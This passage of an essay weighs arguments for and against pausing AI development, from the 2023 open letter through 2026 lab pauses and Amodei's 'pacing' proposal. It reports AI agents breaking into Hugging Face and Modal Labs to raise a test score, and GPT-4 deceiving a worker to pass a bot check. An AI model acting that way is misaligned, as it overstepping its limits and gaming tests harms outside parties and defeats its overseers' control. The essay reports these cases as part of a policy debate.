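Some companies did stop part of their work that summer. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that this made it the second leading lab to reveal such a halt. Axios reported that Anthropic also moved about 150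 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

These halts resembled the second and fourth steps of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which a developer stops, then repairs its safeguards. But real incidents rather than failed audits triggered the halts, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

Amodei then proposed a way to slow the whole industry. His September plan began with embedded evaluators, followed by common safety standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to coordinate with governments such as China's. He called this "pacing" and said it did not mean halting training. He hoped it would add a year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability.

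Amodei (2026) opposed a full stop even more firmly in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

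Although Amodei rejects a general pause, he accepts in the same essay that the law might have to stop an individual training run. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he says governments should be able to block a model's training as well as its release if the model poses an unacceptable risk to the public. This is close to the legally binding version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme.

In that essay Amodei also explained why Anthropic had delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. He said the company wanted time to improve the new model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that more than 100 technical staff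 would move from work on advancing the models to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic would postpone the run again if necessary.

Anthropic's delay was public, as the 2023 letter had called for, but it did not bind the company's rivals. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would spend the weeks refining the result, as it might have done anyway. Another thought an employee would expose a fake delay. Embedded evaluators could settle such doubts if they were free to publish what they saw. Even a real delay of this length would probably postpone dangerous AI by only a few days.

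In the AI Futures Project's response to Amodei, Lifland argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, which goes well beyond the 2023 letter's limit on large training runs. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and the two countries could then negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

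Much of the disagreement is about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The AI Futures Project expects alignment to need many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

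If the AI Futures Project is right, Piper's pause at the brink could last as long as alignment research needed only if China stopped too. Governments would have to negotiate a joint pause, and work out how to verify it, well before anyone reached the brink.

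## What did accelerationists and AI ethics scholars object to?

Piper's 2023 post does not respond to the accelerationists, who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible, or to the AI ethics scholars, who thought the letter focused on the wrong harms. Much of their criticism came later. The accelerationists' strongest argument is that delaying AI leads to deaths that it could have prevented, a point Piper accepted in a later post. The scholars' objection is a more serious challenge to her argument, because she wants to slow AI down mainly to keep it from escaping human control, and they doubt that this danger should come first.

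The two groups were not allies. When a movement called effective accelerationism appeared on Twitter in 2022, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru called its followers "absolutely bonkers", according to RealClearBooks' *Tech Strikes Back* (2024).

### The price of delay

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the best-known case for speed in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He argues that human intelligence is behind almost every improvement in how people live, so a technology that adds to it should improve almost everything. He expects a patient tutor for every child, an assistant for every scientist, faster growth and new medicines. He concludes that developing AI is "a moral obligation". That October he went further in a manifesto quoted in Fortune (2023): "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives." He called preventable deaths caused by holding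 AI back "a form of murder".

Andreessen complains in the essay about people who want "a ban on AI development". He apparently has the letter in mind, since he links to a news story about it, but the letter asked only for a temporary limit on the largest training runs. He also thinks the greatest risk is that China will win the race. The Future of Life Institute had already replied in its FAQ that six months was too short for others to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system they can't control.

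Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is older than the letter. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote as Beff Jezos. He and another pseudonymous author, bayeslord, set out its ideas in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They argue from physics that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture and consume usable energy. They see life, intelligence and capitalism as ways of doing this better, and want to help the process along.

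The accelerationists' case against regulation can be made without the physics. They argue that interventions misfire because regulators work with models far simpler than the society they are trying to steer. They also argue that rules reduce the variety a society needs to adapt, citing Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, by which a population's average fitness rises at a rate set by how much fitness varies among its members.

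But natural selection works by letting many variants fail while others survive. Piper fears a failure that leaves no survivors, and more variety doesn't help with that. Verdon and bayeslord also have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so they would accept machines as the successors to human intelligence. Piper would regard that outcome as the disaster. The fact that physics favours something also doesn't mean people should want it. One reader of the notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a cancer patient because the universe wills her body to feed younger living things.

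Piper took the harm of delay seriously. Her post *The costs of caution* (2023) replied to Josh Cason, who had asked on Twitter what a moratorium would mean for terminally ill people hoping for a cure. She wrote that about 150,000 people die every day, that sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths, and that five million families a year bury a child under five.

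Piper then considered how AI might speed up medical research. Instead of tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, there could be hundreds of millions, all better than any human. A cure for cancer that people might have expected in 2200 could arrive within years once AI can do the research humans do. Her grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought faster AI might be their best chance of living much longer. She still wanted to slow AI development because the risk of an irreversible catastrophe seemed too high.

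Piper doesn't put numbers on that judgement, but her figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose advanced AI would immediately end all deaths, and a pause delays it by a full six months. The delay then costs about 27 million lives. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

27 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.34 percentage points.

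A pause that delayed advanced AI by only ten days would allow at most 1.5 million deaths that AI could have prevented, and would need to lower the risk by about 0.02 percentage points to offset them. The actual number of deaths would be lower because no technology would end all deaths at once. Readers of Piper's post pointed out that clinical trials and manufacturing would still take time.

Andreessen is right that delaying AI would do terrible harm, but that alone does little to settle whether to delay. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is practically zero should oppose a delay, while someone who thinks it is several percent should accept one if the extra time removes even a modest part of the danger. One of Piper's readers also noted that people who would rather not take the risk have no way to opt out.

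The calculation also leaves out future generations, so it doesn't depend on longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. Some critics object to that view. The essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* argues that very distant effects are too uncertain to justify large sacrifices now. Piper can accept this, since the people she worries about include her own grandparents and everyone else now living.

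### Ng and LeCun's narrower case

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed the pause without joining the accelerationists. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that somebody had falsely added LeCun's name to the letter. On 7 April 2023, Ng and LeCun held an online discussion about why they thought the pause was a bad idea.

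Ng thought better models would help people in education and health care. He saw no realistic way to stop every team from building them unless governments stepped in, and he thought governments would set a terrible precedent by halting a technology they didn't understand. LeCun wanted governments to regulate products and leave research alone. He thought human-level AI was far off and that it was too early to design safeguards for a system nobody yet knew how to build.

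Piper shared Ng's doubts about enforcement. LeCun's distinction between products and research is harder to reconcile with her view, because she wanted audits before developers trained a dangerous model. An incident in July 2026 supports her position. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during an internal test, which a rule covering only products would not have applied to.

### The wrong harms?

The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the biases and environmental impact of large language models. Its title compares the models to parrots because they produce fluent language without understanding it. Four of its authors, Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, did not welcome the citation. On 31 March 2023 they published a *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* in reply through DAIR, the research institute Gebru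 founded.

The AI ethics scholars wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy it. Their examples, quoted in PC Gamer, were companies exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media spreading through the world, and power becoming concentrated in a few hands. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and labour practices. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds had overshadowed these proposals.

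Mitchell, then at Hugging Face, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the letter also cited, had studied how today's AI could influence decisions on nuclear war and climate change. She objected that AI could worsen such dangers without reaching human-level intelligence.

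Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, answered that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. He added that citing researchers on one point did not mean they endorsed the letter. In its FAQ, the institute listed discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power among its concerns, and said it had supported the EU's AI Act and American work on standards for AI risk. It also conceded that it might be wrong about how soon human-level AI would arrive.

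This is a reasonable defence of the institute, but it helps Piper less, because the letter did at least mention propaganda and jobs, while her post is almost entirely about alignment and the race between labs. The DAIR statement also challenges the way she frames the choice. It says the race to build larger models is "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". In 2023 Piper mostly discussed speed. Her ideal was to "inch toward transformative AI", with no suggestion that people might decide against building it.

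Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised the letter in more detail on their blog, in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, work and safety were the right subjects, but thought the signatories had picked the speculative version of each:

- **Misinformation:** The letter warned of machine-made propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor thought propagandists already had the tools to write it and struggled mainly to spread it. They worried more that people would trust false answers. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41.
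- **Work:** The letter asked whether AI should automate all jobs. They expected AI to shift power from workers to companies, and pointed to artists whose work companies had used without payment and to people who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT for less than two dollars an hour.
- **Safety:** The letter asked about losing control of civilisation. They were concerned about hackers who could turn an AI assistant against its own user, leak private data or spread a worm from one assistant to another.

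They also thought a pause was the wrong tool. Language models were getting cheaper, and a compressed model comparable to GPT-3 could already run on a 2020 laptop. They wrote that new abilities were coming more from connecting models to other software than from making the models bigger.

This objection applies directly to Piper, who had singled out larger training runs as the one thing it might make sense to slow. A laptop model as good as GPT-3 is not an argument against limiting models stronger than GPT-4. But the second half of their argument has held up well. Although companies did keep building bigger models, by 2026 so much progress came from other work that delaying pretraining alone would do little to slow AI development.

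In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a broader essay, "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes their complaint that both utopians and pessimists treat AI as "akin to a separate species". Piper had used nearly the same language in *The costs of caution*, describing chatbots as an early stage towards "a second intelligent species". If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, Piper is wrong about the main reason to slow down, and Andreessen expects too much from AI.

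Narayanan called the long-term concerns "valid" in a tweet quoted by Techdirt, but said people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Reading about AI catastrophes made people worry more about catastrophes, but no less about bias or misinformation. Lawmakers and funders might behave differently, since they have limited time and money. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, takes long-term risks seriously in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) but doesn't want human-level AI to be the sole focus.

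### Are the risks still speculative?

Andreessen dismissed the danger on the simpler ground that AI is not alive, so it has no goals and will no more come to life than a toaster will. The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, noticed that Andreessen had described AI as infinitely patient and compassionate a few pages earlier.

Piper fears that an AI system, whether or not it is alive, could pursue a target in ways its developers didn't intend. In 2023 the evidence for this was thin. The Future of Life Institute could point to a test in which GPT-4, when prompted, tricked a worker into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. By 2026 the evidence was much stronger. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents that hacked Hugging Face also broke into another company, Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity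 test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Several outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the episode may have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had promised to pause development. OpenAI had not confirmed this, and said that no model planned for upcoming release was involved.

Andreessen had asked what testable hypothesis people worried about AI could offer. One was that AI agents would attack outsiders without being told to, and this has come true. The claim that an AI could defeat every human attempt to stop it remains a forecast. Andreessen also asked how anyone would know when AI was entering "a danger zone", which is a real problem for Piper's plan because it relies on people recognising when danger is close.

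The breach fits the ethics scholars' account. A company built the agents, gave them a target and failed to contain them, so one can hold that company responsible without any theory of digital minds. The breach is harder to reconcile with the view that AI is a normal technology that spreads slowly, because the agents did their damage before any customer had adopted them.

Bender still held her view at the start of 2026. According to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), she told National Geographic that companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money". In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she denies that the term refers to any coherent set of technologies. She may be right about the term, but agents that can break into a company are dangerous regardless of what people call them.

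### Who gains from slowing down?

Both groups of critics suspected that warnings about AI served the companies that issued them. Andreessen borrowed an economists' explanation of reform movements, using the American ban on alcohol as his example. "Baptists" sincerely believed in the ban, while "bootleggers" supported it because it made their illegal sales profitable. In AI, he thought, the bootleggers were chief executives who wanted regulation to protect them from start-ups and free, openly available models. The scholars thought the companies gained from hype, because a product that might end the world sounds very powerful. In PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*, Dylan Baker of DAIR made this charge against a May 2023 statement on extinction risk that many AI executives had signed. Alex Hanna and Bender made a similar charge in Scientific American.

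Tegmark found the suspicion about Musk "quite hilarious" and told Reuters that Musk had not helped draft the letter, though Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. Piper was more sympathetic to the critics. She wrote in her Planned Obsolescence post that companies "inevitably" try to shape regulation to hurt their competitors, and that a proposal will win less support if it looks like an attempt to take a rival's business. She preferred a policy that "creates costs for all players".

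Critics repeated the charge as the companies' warnings grew stronger. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of stoking fear to get regulation that suited it, and LeCun said much the same a month later. The calls for pacing in 2026 are open to the same suspicion. By then Altman, whose company was among the leaders, was saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". If the leading companies agree on speed limits, they may also protect their lead, and they can meet expensive safety standards more easily than a start-up can.

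However, self-interest cannot easily explain every call to slow AI down. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* welcomed the employees' pacing letter but called it too weak, and no AI company would profit from a complete stop. Mowshowitz defended the letter by arguing that companies and governments must prepare to cooperate before they need to, whatever they think about slowing down today. Accelerationists have interests at stake too, since Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies.

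Whether the burden is shared, as Piper prefers, is a better test than guessing at motives. Anthropic's six-week delay meets this test only in part, because it burdened Anthropic but not its rivals. Binding audits of every frontier developer would come closer, provided the audited companies didn't write the rules.
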